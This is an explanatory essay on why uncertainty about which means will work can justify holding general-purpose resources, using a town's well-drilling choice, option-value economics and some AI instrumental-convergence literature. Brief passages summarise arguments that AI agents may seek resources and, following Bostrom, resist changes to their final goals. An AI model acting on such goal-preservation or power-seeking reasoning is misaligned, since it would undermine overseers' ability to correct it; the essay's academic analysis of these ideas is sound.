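# Uncertainty about which means will work as a reason to acquire general-purpose resources

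## What is the argument, and which uncertainty does it concern?

People, firms and machines often have a fixed goal and know what it is, but do not know which available course of action will achieve it. This is uncertainty about means. For example, a doctor wants a patient to recover but cannot tell which of several drugs will work, and an army wants to hold a border but cannot tell where the attack will come. One response is to acquire things that would help under many of the possibilities, such as money, energy, computing power, skills and freedom of action. Economists and decision theorists study the reasoning behind this response for its own sake. Writers on artificial intelligence are interested in it because it might lead machines with very different aims to gather the same resources.

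A final goal is something an agent values for its own sake, and a means is whatever it does or obtains to reach a goal. A specific means helps only if one particular way of reaching the goal turns out to work, while a general-purpose resource can help with many of the ways that might work.

Suppose a town needs a well before the dry season. Its final goal is for its people to have water to drink, and only a well will provide it. Exactly one of four possible sites has water underneath, and nobody yet knows which. The town council can afford only one of two plans. It can buy a drilling rig now and fix it permanently at one site, or it can keep the cash, wait for a survey, and hire a rig for the site the survey favours.

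The fixed rig is a specific means, able to produce a well at the right site but useless anywhere else. The cash is a general-purpose resource, which the council has to convert into drilling at a particular place before it gets any water. This conversion usually has drawbacks. The hire firm charges a fee, the survey takes weeks, and the hired rig may drill more slowly than the one the town could have bought.

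A resource is general only relative to a stated set of means. A rig on wheels would serve all four sites, so relative to those sites it is as general as cash. If the list also includes a pipeline from the river and a fleet of water carts, the rig looks rather specific. Cash covers the longer list too if someone within reach hires out rigs and sells pipe, but it covers none of these means if nobody does.

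### The argument in steps

The argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. The agent has a fixed goal and knows what it is.
2. The agent does not know which of several candidate means will achieve the goal.
3. Some resource would serve many of those candidates.
4. That resource costs less than preparing for each candidate separately.
5. So the agent has a reason to acquire the resource.

In the town's case, the goal is water, the candidates are the four sites, and cash can pay for drilling at any of them. Four fixed rigs would cost four times the budget, while the cash plan costs the budget once. The council therefore has a reason to hold cash. (It happens to have the cash already. If it had started with a barn full of grain that it could trade either for a rig or for coin, the same reasoning would have told in favour of acquiring the coin.)

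"A reason" is a modest conclusion. It means that something counts in favour of the resource, and other considerations can outweigh it.

The first two premises describe the agent's situation, so they are true only of some agents, and there is little to dispute about them in the abstract. The doubtful premises are 3, that the resource serves many of the candidate means, and 4, that acquiring it takes less effort than preparing for each of them.

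Premise 3 is hard to check. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) defends a version of the claim that power is useful for most goals, but concedes that it takes "quite a bit of idealization" to suppose that generic resources help an agent to achieve any end whatever. In the well example, the supposition fails if neighbouring towns have already hired every rig in the district. The cash, which seemed to protect against four separate risks, is then useless at all four sites.

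Premise 4 makes the wrong comparison. If the council did not keep the money, it would buy one rig, not four, and put it at the most promising site, so keeping the cash has to do better than that. Arbital's *Instrumental convergence*, an article in an online encyclopaedia, illustrates the general mistake with a traveller bound for San Francisco. Paying $20,000 for a plane ticket would help him get there, but it is a bad idea if someone else sells a ticket for $400. Showing that an option is better than doing nothing does not show that it is the best one available. For the well, the council can settle the matter with a short formula that weighs the chance of guessing the right site now against the losses from converting the cash later.

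The list also omits the premise that the council will know more when it spends the money than it knows today. Without that premise, cash need not be better than an early guess. If there were no survey and the four sites looked equally promising, the council would have a one in four chance of picking the right site whether it chose now or next month, and waiting would lose it a month of drilling. Premises 1 to 4 do not rule out this case.

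### Three uncertainties that are easy to confuse

Uncertainty about means is similar to two other kinds of uncertainty. An agent may be unsure what it will want later or what task it will have to perform, and an observer may be unsure what the agent wants. All three appear in explanations of why agents gather resources, often in a single paragraph, but they support different conclusions, and any one can occur without the others.

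The original story contains only uncertainty about means. The town wants water and will keep wanting it, and a traveller who has read the council's minutes knows this as well as anybody. The only unknown is where the water is.

Now suppose the survey is finished, and everyone knows that the eastern site has water and how to drill there. But the townspeople are arguing about whether to stay at all. By spring they may prefer to move to the coast, and then they will want boats. The council knows how to get either a well or boats, but it keeps its cash because it can't tell which the town will want. The traveller still knows everything about what the town wants today.

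In the last version, the council knows its goal, will not change it, and knows exactly how to reach it. The traveller, who hasn't read the council's minutes, sees people stacking timber behind the hall and cannot tell whether they mean to build a well-head, a bridge or a wall. His uncertainty gives the town no reason to do anything.

A practical test is to ask what would end the uncertainty. The council in the original story needs a fact about groundwater, the divided town needs to make a decision about its own future, and the traveller needs to look at the minutes.

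The difference also appears in the mathematics. A utility function $u$ scores outcomes by how well they meet the agent's goal. An agent that is unsure only about means keeps one utility function and averages over states of the world. It picks the action $a$ with the highest value of $\sum_s p(s)\,u(a,s)$, where $s$ runs over the places the water might be and $p(s)$ is the probability of each. An agent that is unsure of its future goals averages over utility functions, computing $\sum_k q_k\,u_k(a)$, where $q_k$ is the chance that it will come to have goal $k$. The observer calculates the share of the agent's possible goals for which a given action is best. He uses this share to forecast what the agent will do, but no agent is maximising it.

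An observer who mistakes his own uncertainty for the agent's can get the forecast badly wrong. Suppose the traveller thinks the council is equally likely to build a well, a mill, a bridge or a wall, and each project needs different equipment, which is cheapest if the town buys it today. A council that was undecided among the four might well keep its cash. But this council has already chosen its project, so it buys the equipment at once. The traveller should therefore predict no saving, even though saving would have made sense for a council with his probabilities.

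Observers do sometimes have good grounds to predict resource-gathering. In an example from Arbital, a visitor to a distant planet finds giant metal pipes crossed by superconducting cables. He doesn't know what the builders were making, but he can guess that they built the cables on purpose, because efficient transport of energy would be useful for a very wide range of projects. This inference holds even if the builders knew exactly what they wanted and how to get it, so it doesn't depend on uncertainty about means.

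Tarsney's formal model separates the questions. It represents an observer's ignorance of the agent's goals by drawing the agent's utility function at random. The agent itself is certain that its utilities will not change, so it has no doubt about its future goals. It may still face chance events on the way to an outcome, so the model has room for uncertainty about means, but the random draw does not represent that uncertainty.

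Another reason to treat uncertainty about future goals separately is that the agent may not want to provide for goals it does not yet have. Bostrom (2012) argues in *The Superintelligent Will* that an agent has an instrumental reason to prevent changes to its final goals, since it is more likely to achieve them if it still has them later. If such an agent learned that its goals might change, it could spend its money on preventing the change. Saving for the new goals would make sense only if it already cared about satisfying them. Uncertainty about means does not raise this problem, because the agent still wants the same thing when it spends the money as when it saved it.

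Future tasks are a borderline case. A drilling crew whose employer will name its job next month may know how to carry out every job on the employer's list, but it hasn't been told what to achieve. The crew could describe itself as having one fixed goal, to do whatever the employer says, and count the unknown job as uncertainty about means. That description is not much use, because almost any change of purpose can be redescribed in the same way.

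The argument in the numbered premises is about uncertainty about means and nothing else. Its older statements are less strict.

### Hobbes and Simmel

In *Leviathan* (1651), the English philosopher Thomas Hobbes attributed to all mankind a "perpetual and restless desire of power after power". He had already defined a man's power in general as his "present means", so the desire is for more means. In chapter 11, he explains this desire only partly by greed. Even a man who would be content with moderate power seeks more, because he "cannot assure the power and means to live well" that he has now unless he acquires more. Hobbes gives the example of kings, who have the greatest power and work to secure it by laws at home and wars abroad.

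This is an argument from uncertainty about means, because the goal, living well, stays the same and the doubt is about whether the present way of reaching it will keep working. The source of the doubt is different from that in the well example, where raising money does not change where the water is. Hobbes's man is afraid of other people. According to chapter 13, someone who plants, builds or settles in a good spot can expect others to join forces and take it from him. If he arms himself, his neighbours have more to fear and arm in turn. So when one man acquires more to deal with his own uncertainty, he adds to everyone else's, and this rivalry causes some of the restlessness that Hobbes describes. A town alone with its four sites would not have this reason to keep acquiring resources.

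Hobbes also shifts to uncertainty about future goals. In the same passage, he describes happiness as a continual movement of desire from one object to the next, and says a person seeks to secure "the way of his future desire". In the full chapter (*Of the Difference of Manners* in the Standard Ebooks edition), he also denies that life has any "utmost aim". Someone who has no utmost aim and whose desires keep changing has a reason to gather means that does not depend on premise 1.

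The German sociologist Georg Simmel (1978), in *The Philosophy of Money* (a translation of a work first published in 1900), comes closer to the mechanism. He held that a sum of money is worth as much as any object it could buy plus "the value of free choice between innumerable other objects", even though its owner will buy only one of them. He extended the point to time. Fish caught in summer can be eaten at once but will not keep, while furs will keep but are no use until winter. Money has both advantages, since its owner can spend it now or later. Simmel contrasted money with a trained worker's skill, which the worker can hardly ever move from one trade to another. Capital in the form of money moves between uses "at worst with a loss, but often with a gain", and by loss he meant the cost of conversion.

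Simmel offered no way to calculate the bonus, and for an agent with a fixed goal it is smaller than he made it sound. A council that wants water gains nothing from being able to buy silk or a piano. It benefits only from being able to choose among four sites, and once it knows which site has the water, that choice adds no value either. Simmel wrote of innumerable objects because he was thinking of owners whose goals are not fixed. He said that a tool outlasts its first use and can be put to others that nobody could foresee, and that money has more unpredictable uses than any other tool. This describes uncertainty about future goals at least as well as uncertainty about means.

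### The link to convergent instrumental goals

Bostrom's paper also introduces the idea that brought the argument to the attention of people who study artificial intelligence. An instrumental value, or instrumental goal, is something an agent pursues as a means. Bostrom calls such a value convergent if attaining it would make success more likely for agents with many different final goals, in many different circumstances. He infers that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue these values. Philosophers dispute how widely this inference holds, including Gallow, who tests it on agents with randomly selected desires. Uncertainty about means is relevant to the definition because agents with quite different final goals may all be unsure how to reach them, and money or energy might then help each of them.

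Bostrom gives a different reason for acquiring resources. He argues that with mature technology an agent could use matter and energy for almost any purpose, so even an agent that knew exactly how to proceed would usually want more of them. He makes an exception for agents that lack the technology to convert generic resources into something useful, since acquiring them may not be worthwhile. This exception covers a council that has a full treasury but no rig to hire.

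## When is a general-purpose resource worth more than the best specific means?

Conversion loss is most extreme when the council has a full treasury but no rig to hire. More often, the council can turn its cash into drilling but may lose some of its value in the process. It has to weigh that loss against the better choice of site it gets by waiting, and a model with three numbers is enough to compare the two.

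Let a working well be worth 1 and no well be worth 0. Leftover cash counts for nothing, because the town wants only water. The value of a plan is then the probability that it produces a well before the dry season. The three numbers are also probabilities:

- $p$ is the probability that the likeliest site has the water. With four sites it cannot be lower than 0.25.
- $q$ is the probability that the survey names the right site in time.
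- $c$ is the probability that the council, once it has picked the right site, gets a well out of its cash. If it has a 0.8 chance of finding a rig to hire, and the hired rig has a 0.75 chance of finishing before the dry season, then $c$ is 0.6.

If the council commits now, it installs the rig at the site most likely to have water. The rig produces a well if and only if the water is there, so this plan is worth $p$.

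If the council holds cash, it waits for the survey. With probability $q$ the survey names the right site, and the council then succeeds with probability $c$. This adds $qc$ to the value of the plan. With probability $1-q$ the survey produces no result in time, and the council falls back on the likeliest site. That site is right with probability $p$, and the drilling again succeeds with probability $c$, which adds $(1-q)pc$. The cash plan is therefore worth

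$$qc + (1-q)pc = c\,[\,q + (1-q)p\,].$$

The part in square brackets is the chance that the council picks the right site, and $c$ is the chance that it can still make use of a right choice.

The derivation assumes that the survey is equally likely to fail wherever the water is, so a failed survey leaves $p$ unchanged. It also assumes that the fixed rig never breaks down. If breakdowns meant that the rig produced a well at the right site only with probability $d$, the comparison would depend on $c/d$. So $c$ measures how well late drilling works relative to early drilling.

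### Three cases

Suppose first that the four sites are equally likely ($p = 0.25$), the survey works four times in five ($q = 0.8$), and the conversion rate $c$ is 0.6. The council then picks the right site with probability $0.8 + 0.2 \times 0.25 = 0.85$. Holding cash gives the town a $0.6 \times 0.85 = 0.51$ chance of water, about double the fixed rig's 0.25, even though two in five of the council's correct choices produce no water.

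Suppose the town has good evidence for the eastern site, which raises $p$ to 0.7, and nothing else changes. If the council waits, it picks the right site with probability $0.8 + 0.2 \times 0.7 = 0.94$. The cash is worth 0.564 after conversion and the fixed rig is worth 0.7, so the council should buy the rig.

In the last case, the sites are again equally likely, but there is no survey, so $q = 0$. The cash is worth $0.6 \times 0.25 = 0.15$, and the rig is worth 0.25.

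Waiting improves the council's choice only when the survey works and the most likely site would have been wrong, which has probability $q(1-p)$. But waiting also means the council loses a fraction $1-c$ of its correct choices in conversion.

| $p$ | $q$ | $c$ | Fixed rig | Gain from a better choice | Loss in conversion | Cash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.25 | 0.60 | 0.34 | 0.51 |
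| 0.70 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.70 | 0.24 | 0.376 | 0.564 |
| 0.25 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.15 |

The survey is as reliable in the second row as in the first, but it is much less useful to the council because it usually only confirms what the council already thought.

A survey could also fail by naming the wrong site. If it always named a site but was wrong one time in five, the council in the first case would do best to drill at the site it named. The council would never fall back on its own guess, so the cash would be worth $0.6 \times 0.8 = 0.48$ instead of 0.51.

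### The break-even conversion rate

Cash beats the rig when $c\,[q + (1-q)p]$ is greater than $p$. Dividing both sides by the bracket gives the conversion rate that the council needs:

$$c > \frac{p}{q + (1-q)p}.$$

With $q = 0.8$, the break-even rate is $0.25/0.85$, or about 0.29, when the four sites are equally likely, and $0.7/0.94$, or about 0.74, when the most likely site has a probability of 0.7. So a council with no idea where the water is can lose about seven in ten of its correct choices in conversion and still break even, while one with a strong favourite can lose only about one in four.

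If there is no survey, the break-even rate is 1, so any conversion loss makes waiting the worse plan. If the survey is certain to work, the break-even rate is $p$. So no improvement to the survey could change the answer in the second case. Even a perfect one would leave the cash worth 0.6, less than the rig's 0.7. In the first case, a rather poor survey would be enough, since the cash is worth more than the rig as long as $q$ is above about 0.22.

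The council can also hold $q$ and $c$ fixed and ask how sure of a site it has to be before it should buy the rig. With $q = 0.8$ and $c = 0.6$, the answer is about 0.55, only a little better than even odds.

According to *Mapping groundwater in regolith and fractured bedrock using geophysics*, the success rate for drilling in the weathered bedrock of southern Africa can be as low as 30%, and the more sophisticated surveys can raise it to 70%. If a survey raised a village's chance of picking a good site from 0.3 to 0.7, the break-even conversion rate would be $0.3/0.7$, or about 0.43. This example is favourable because it pairs the low end of the unaided rate with the high end of the surveyed one. A village with better unaided odds, or a cheaper survey, would probably need a higher conversion rate.

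The break-even rate supplies the comparison with the best single site that premise 4 of the original argument lacked.

### Uncertainty lowers the value of both plans

The cash is worth less in the more uncertain of the first two cases, 0.51 against 0.564. Even so, the decision changes because the rig loses far more of its value.

Suppose the council starts with $p = 0.7$ and then discovers that the evidence for the eastern site was a clerical error, so $p$ falls to 0.25. The rig's value also falls from 0.7 to 0.25. The value of the cash falls by only $c(1-q) = 0.12$ times as much, because the council with cash relies on its own guess only when the survey fails, and benefits from a correct guess only when the conversion works. If the survey were perfect, the cash would be worth 0.6 both before and after the discovery. In this model, no values of $q$ and $c$ make the cash worth more as $p$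 falls.

The council should now switch from the rig to cash, but it is worse off than before because the town's chance of getting water under the best plan has fallen from 0.7 to 0.51.

Uncertainty about means can be a reason to hold a general-purpose resource instead of a specific means, but it doesn't show that the resource will do much good. With 100 equally likely sites, a survey that works one time in ten, and a conversion rate of 0.2, the cash is worth about 0.022 and the rig 0.01. Cash is more than twice as good, but the town will almost certainly not get water with either.

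Greater uncertainty does not always lead agents to acquire more resources, even when it makes general-purpose resources better to hold. The council in the model already has its budget. Suppose instead that it has to raise the money first, and that doing so would be as bad for the town as losing a 0.6 chance of a well. When $p$ is 0.7, the money is worth raising because the council can buy the rig. When $p$ is 0.25, cash is the better thing to hold, but the best available plan is worth only 0.51, so the council should not raise the money.

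Economists ask a similar question about liquid assets, which an owner can readily exchange for others. Kapur (2010), in *Liquidity Preference and Information*, starts from the common suggestion that great uncertainty in an economic crisis strengthens people's preference for liquidity. Like Jones and Ostroy (1984), in *Flexibility and Uncertainty*, he relates that preference to the information the investor expects to receive. The well model shows why it helps to distinguish that information from uncertainty. A better survey makes the cash more valuable and leaves the rig's value at $p$, whereas greater uncertainty about the site lowers the value of the rig and usually of the cash. Either change can make the council prefer cash, but only the better survey benefits the town.

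### Why it helps to choose after learning

If we set aside conversion loss for the moment, a council that waits for the survey can expect to choose at least as well as one that commits now. The first case shows why. The survey can identify any one of the four sites or produce nothing, and each of these five results has a probability of 0.2. The table gives the chance that a site is the right one after each result.

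| Council drills at | Survey names north | Survey names east | Survey names south | Survey names west | No result | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| North | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| East | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| South | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| West | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Best site for that result | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.85 |

A council that commits now has to choose one row and accept its average of 0.25, while a council that waits can take the best entry in each column, for an average of 0.85. The best entry in each column is at least as large as the entry in the chosen row, so the average of the best entries is at least as large as that row's average.

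The same reasoning works for any list of actions and any set of results. Skyrms, in *The Value of Knowledge*, sets out a compact proof that he credits to the statistician I. J. Good. Write $g(k,j)$ for the value of action $j$ after result $k$, multiplied by the probability of that result. Then

$$\sum_k \max_j g(k,j) \;\ge\; \max_j \sum_k g(k,j).$$

The left side is the value of choosing after the result, and the right side is the value of choosing before it. The two are equal if one action is best whatever the result. A survey that could never change the council's decision would therefore be worth nothing to it.

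Bradley and Steele (2016), in *Can free evidence be bad?*, illustrate the point with a bet. One urn holds ten black marbles and another holds ten white ones. Someone tosses a fair coin to choose an urn and draws a marble. A gambler can bet on black, winning 3 if the marble is black and losing 1 if it is white. If she bets without knowing which urn was chosen, she can expect to make $0.5 \times 3 - 0.5 \times 1 = 1$. If she can find out first, she bets only when it is the black urn and can expect to make $0.5 \times 3 + 0.5 \times 0 = 1.5$. That is an average, and half the time she learns that it is the white urn and makes nothing, which is less than she expected from betting blind.

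Suppose their example also has a conversion loss, so that the bookmaker pays only 60% of the usual winnings to anyone who asks about the urn before betting. The gambler who asks can then expect $0.5 \times 1.8 = 0.9$, so she should bet blind. The information is as good as before, but she now wins less when she bets on it. If the bookmaker paid two-thirds of the usual winnings, asking and betting blind would have the same expected value.

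The proof assumes that the actions available after learning are as good as the ones available before. Skyrms shows how this can fail with a film in which the comedian Costello has to keep a match dry until it is needed, and uses it up by lighting it early to check that it is dry. The council's loss is only partial, because once it has the survey result it can still drill, but late and with a hired rig instead of early with its own. The inequality guarantees that 0.85 is at least as large as 0.25, but it doesn't apply to 0.51, which is what remains after the council has converted its cash.

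With no conversion loss, $c$ is 1 and the cash is worth $q + (1-q)p$, which is never less than $p$. Kapur studies a model of this kind, in which an investor either commits everything permanently to one of several assets or holds cash that he can later convert into any of them for free. Cash can still be the worse choice, because an asset may also pay something in the first period, when cash earns nothing. The town's fixed rig, for example, might bring in a little income from the day the council bought it. If that income were worth more than 0.26 on the model's scale, it would outweigh the advantage of cash in the first case.

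The same caution applies to the idea that more options can't hurt. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), a preprint on how AI might cause a catastrophe, states that if an agent's goal and circumstances stay the same, adding to the plans it can follow cannot lower the expected value of the best one. It adds that acquiring resources can take time, change the agent's circumstances, or provoke others to respond. A council with both the rig and the cash would do at least as well as a council with only the rig. But the actual council has to choose between them, and Tarsney observes that most choices, if not all, close off some possibilities that other choices leave open.

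### Three ways a general resource can help

So far the council has used its cash in only one way, by waiting to learn something and then converting it. The formula covers only this use because it is limited to one attempt at one site. A general resource can also let its owner try again after a failure or pursue several means at once.

To see the value of trying again, take the case with four equally likely sites and no survey. Suppose hiring a rig for one dig costs half the council's budget, so it can pay for two digs. The first dig succeeds with probability $0.25 \times 0.6 = 0.15$. If it fails, the council moves to another site, which adds another 0.15. The cash now gives a 0.30 chance of success, which beats the fixed rig's 0.25, even though the formula put the cash at 0.15. The council here learns from the failed dig instead of a survey, and a council whose only rig is fixed to the ground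 couldn't use what it learned.

This depends on having enough time. If the second dig started so late that its conversion rate was only 0.3, it would add 0.075, and the total of 0.225 would be less than the fixed rig's. It also depends on how the remaining probability is spread across the other sites, which $p$ does not determine. Suppose the likeliest site has a probability of 0.5. Two digs are certain to include the right site if one other site has the remaining 0.5, but they include it only two times in three if three other sites share the remainder equally. Later attempts usually add less because they go to less likely sites.

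Organisations that drill many wells rely on being able to drill again after a dry hole, which costs money. If each hole has the same independent chance of success, a programme with a 30% success rate drills an average of about 3.3 holes for each working well, while one with a 70% rate drills about 1.4. *Rural boreholes and wells in Africa* (2003), an article based on four groundwater projects, estimates that basic water security for 100 million rural people would cost about $5 billion, and warns that the cost could double or triple if success rates do not improve. A large programme can treat a dry hole as an expense, but a town with one budget and one season may not be able to drill again.

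A specific means sometimes allows a second attempt too. Suppose the council could move a rig that had found nothing and set it up elsewhere, with a 0.35 chance of still getting a well in time. In the first case, committing now would then be worth about $0.25 + 0.75 \times 0.35 = 0.51$, the same as holding cash. The formula favours cash partly because it assumes the council can never move the rig.

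A council can also try several means at once, without a survey or a second attempt. Suppose it can divide its cash among four light rigs and drill all the sites at the same time. One rig will be at the right site, and if it has a 0.4 chance of reaching the water there, the plan is worth 0.4. That is better than the fixed rig when $p$ is 0.25 and worse when $p$ is 0.7. The formula gives the same value for a perfect survey followed by a conversion rate of 0.4, because a council that drills everywhere doesn't need to find out where the water is.

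Some resources cover several possibilities without having to be divided among them. A doctor who doesn't know which of several bacteria has infected a patient can prescribe an antibiotic that acts against all of them. Suppose it has a 60% chance of curing the patient whichever bacterium is responsible, while another drug is certain to cure the most likely infection but useless against the rest. The first drug is the better choice if the doctor is less than 60% sure that the patient has the most likely infection.

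## How does the value of keeping options depend on what the agent will learn?

The council's cash is worth holding mainly because the council may learn from the survey where to drill. Economists use the term "option value" for the extra value a choice has because it keeps later choices open and the agent will learn something before making them. They developed the idea in the 1970s for irreversible decisions.

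Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, examined the value of keeping options open for natural land whose worth to later generations is uncertain. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, considered a ring road around Paris that would destroy public forest. He proved that planners who replace each uncertain quantity with its average will make irreversible choices too often.

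Suppose a road through a forest would be worth 10, and the forest, if left standing, will turn out to be worth either 0 or 18 with equal probability. The forest's average value is 9, so a planner who decides now by comparing averages builds the road. A planner who waits to learn the forest's value builds the road if the forest is worth 0 and keeps the forest if it is worth 18, for an average of 14. Waiting is better as long as the delay reduces that average by less than 4. Both planners care only about averages, so the advantage of waiting does not come from a dislike of risk.

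Option value also has an older meaning in cost-benefit analysis. The economist Burton Weisbrod introduced it in 1964 to describe what people would pay to keep a public good available even if they may never use it. For example, a household that is unsure whether it will ever need the train might contribute to a rural railway line. Its payment can make sense even if it learns nothing before it next has to choose.

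### The widget factory

Dixit and Pindyck's 1994 textbook *Investment under Uncertainty* gives the standard example. A factory costs 1,600 and makes one widget a year forever, at no further cost. Widgets sell for 200 now. Next year the price will move to 300 or 100, with equal probability, and stay there. The interest rate is 10%, and a firm that builds the factory cannot get its money back.

If the firm builds now, it pays 1,600 and sells one widget for 200. It can then expect an average of 200 a year forever, which is worth $200/0.1 = 2000$ today. The investment is therefore worth

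$$-1600 + 200 + 2000 = 600.$$

If the firm waits, it will build only if the price rises. At a price of 100, the factory would be worth 1,100 next year, less than it costs. At a price of 300, the firm pays 1,600 a year from now, which is equivalent to about 1,455 today, and receives an income worth 3,000 today. So waiting is worth

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left(3000 - \frac{1600}{1.1}\right) \approx 773.$$

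*Dixit-Pindyck and Arrow-Fisher-Hanemann-Henry Option Concepts in a Finance Framework* (2015) separates the effect of delay from the effect of learning. A firm that committed today to building next year, whatever the price, would get 545. That is about 55 less than it would get by building now, because it loses 200 of income and saves only 145 by paying later. Being able to decide after seeing the price adds 227, which is half of the 455, in today's money, that the firm would lose by building next year at a low price.

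Economists have called both 173 and 227 the option value. The smaller figure, which Dixit and Pindyck use, is how much better off the firm is than if it had to build now or never. The larger figure, which follows Arrow, Fisher and Henry, is what learning adds once the firm has decided not to build today. The larger figure alone doesn't settle whether to wait, because it leaves out the 55 that deferring costs the firm. According to Bernanke's *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment* (1980), a firm should invest only when this cost exceeds the expected value of the information it would gain by waiting. Here 55 is less than 227, so the firm should wait.

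Siddiqui's *TIØ 1*, a set of lecture notes based on the book, shows that the firm would still have this reason to wait even if it could get rid of the risk. It can build now and sell eleven widgets in advance at 200 each, for delivery next year. It gains 1,100 on the contract if the price falls and loses 1,100 if the price rises, so the factory and the contract together are worth 2,200 next year either way. But the investment is still worth only 600 today, because even with the contract, the firm could still build a factory it will regret.

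Whether to wait depends on how bad the bad outcome is and hardly at all on the good outcome. If the high price were 400 instead of 300, both plans would be worth 500 more and the gap between them would still be 173. If the low price were 0 instead of 100, building now would be worth only 100, while waiting would still be worth 773. If the low price were 150, the factory would be worth 1,650 next year even after bad news. The firm would then build regardless of what it learned, so it would have no reason to wait. Siddiqui calls this the bad news principle and credits it to Bernanke.

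For an agent that is uncertain about means, the price can stand for how well a means performs. The factory is then a specific means, the 1,600 is a general-purpose resource, and 300 or 100 is the amount the factory contributes to the agent's goal each year. The example carries over only if the money is useful for something else. If Dixit and Pindyck's firm does not build, it keeps money that is still worth 1,600 to it. An agent with a single fixed goal values money only for the other means it can buy. If there were no other means, the agent would build after either piece of news, because even a poor factory would be better than nothing. Leaving the cost aside, building now would give it 2,200 and building next year only 2,000.

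### Better information usually favours flexibility

Epstein (1980), in *Decision Making and the Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty*, compared agents that are equally uncertain today but expect to learn different amounts. He counted one source of information as better than another if everyone who could use it would do at least as well with it as with the other. When the choice is simply to commit or wait, a better source, like the council's better survey, can only make waiting more attractive compared with committing. It can therefore lead an agent to wait instead of committing, but never the reverse.

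Most choices keep some options open and close others. Jones and Ostroy compare positions by what the agent can move to afterwards. One position is more flexible than another if, in every state of the world and for any amount the agent is willing to spend on moving, the agent can reach everything from the first that it could reach from the second. They show that the more informative the agent's future signals will be, the stronger the reason to choose a more flexible position now.

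An agent can keep options open by buying a specific means as well as by holding money. In an example of Siddiqui's, a power company needs 100 megawatts of capacity now and another 100 next year. One large coal plant would cover both at a total cost, in today's money, of $579 million, while two small oil plants would cost $611 million. But if the company buys one oil plant now, it can see whether oil becomes cheaper or more expensive before choosing the next plant, which reduces the expected cost to $555 million.

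This reasoning assumes that the agent maximises expected value and revises its probabilities correctly. It also assumes that the information arrives whichever position the agent takes, and that today's position affects the future only through the moves it allows and what the agent must give up to make them. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* adds the condition that information must be worth more to an agent in a more flexible position.

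Expecting to learn more can reduce the value of an extra option. Suppose a patient has one of two infections, with equal probability, and can take only one drug. One clinic stocks two drugs, each of which cures one of the infections. A second clinic stocks the same two drugs and a third that cures both. If neither clinic can test the patient, the first has a 0.5 chance of curing him and the second is certain to. If a perfect test will identify the infection before treatment, both are certain to cure him. The test makes the third drug unnecessary, so a clinic that expects the test has less reason to pay for it.

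Epstein found that better information favours flexibility in a model of land use. A planner can turn farmland into highway now or later, but can never turn it back. The more she expects to learn about the value of each, the less land she should pave now. But some improvements in information make no difference. If she would pave more land next year after either of two reports, being able to tell the reports apart gives her no reason to pave less today. Better information changes her current decision only if it separates a report after which she would pave more from one after which she would wish she had paved less.

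### When learning reduces the need for resources

Epstein also found that an agent may save less when it expects to learn more. In his model, a consumer divides wealth among three periods. The return on savings is certain in the first period and uncertain in the second, and the consumer learns something about the uncertain return before deciding how much to save in the second period.

Suppose a household has 100 sacks of grain to last three years. Whatever it doesn't eat in the first year keeps until the second, when it eats some and plants the rest. Each sack it plants yields either four sacks or a quarter of a sack, with equal probability. Let the household get $c^{1-\alpha}/(1-\alpha)$ from eating $c$ sacks in a year, or $\log c$ when $\alpha$ is 1. The larger $\alpha$ is, the more it dislikes having a lean year alongside a good one. If it gives equal weight to all three years, it should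 save the following amounts in the first year:

| $\alpha$ | Learns nothing before planting | Learns the yield before planting |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 71.9 sacks | 73.8 sacks |
| 1 | 66.7 sacks | 66.7 sacks |
| 2 | 71.1 sacks | 70.3 sacks |

Learning the yield lets the household make better use of each sack it saves, which is a reason to save more. It also lets the household live better in later years on the same savings, which is a reason to eat more now. The two effects cancel when $\alpha$ is 1, and the second is stronger when $\alpha$ is above 1. The changes in the table are small, but they go in opposite directions.

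The effect can be much larger when an agent needs a fixed amount of something. Suppose the council must be certain of getting water, and any dig at the right site will reach it. Without a survey, it needs enough money to dig at all four sites, but if it will get a perfect survey first, it needs enough for only one dig. Learning which means will work can therefore reduce the resources an agent needs.

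Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2002), in *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect*, regard the savings case as a rather special exception. When the benefits of an investment add up over time, a good year can make up for a poor one, and expecting to learn is a reason to stay flexible, as usual. They also disagree with Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000) about whether the effect can be separated from risk aversion. In their simulations, expecting to learn reduced savings only when consumers were unwilling to trade consumption in one period for consumption in another, however averse they were to risk. Their defence works well for an investor who wants the largest total return, but less well for a town that needs water this year, since a surplus next year would come too late.

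Epstein's other doubtful case is a firm that has to order machinery before it knows what its product will sell for, but can hire workers afterwards. Better information may lead it to order more machinery or less, depending on how easily workers can replace machines. Narain and colleagues reply that the firm becomes more flexible either way, if we measure flexibility by the range of output it can still produce. A small stock of machines leaves the widest range when workers can easily replace machines, and a large stock does when they can't. This definition is reasonable, but it means we can't tell whether an agent is being flexible just from how much equipment it has bought.

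Climate policy is a more important exception. Some economists had argued that, because warming is hard to reverse, governments that expect to learn more about its damage should cut emissions more now. In *Global Warming, Irreversibility and Learning*, Ulph and Ulph (1997) showed that even the simplest model of warming does not meet Epstein's conditions for settling the question. They then adapted an empirical model and found that, for most parameter values, expecting better information justified smaller cuts now.

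A two-period model shows how this can happen. Emitting $e$ in a period brings a benefit of $e - e^2/2$, so a planner who ignored the damage would emit 1 in each period. The damage is $\theta(e_1+e_2)^2/2$, where $\theta$ is 0 or 1 with equal probability. In the second period, the planner emits until the marginal benefit equals the marginal damage. The marginal damage from first-period emissions is then $\theta(1+e_1)/(1+\theta)$.

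If the planner will learn $\theta$ before the second period, the expected harm from emitting a little more now averages $(1+e_1)/4$. If she will learn nothing, she has to treat $\theta$ as 0.5 throughout, and the expected harm is $(1+e_1)/3$. She chooses first-period emissions so that this harm equals the benefit of emitting a little more now, $1-e_1$, which means she emits 0.6 with learning and 0.5 without. The planner who will learn can emit more now because she can cut back to 0.2 later if warming turns out to be harmful. If it turns out to be harmless, she can emit 1.

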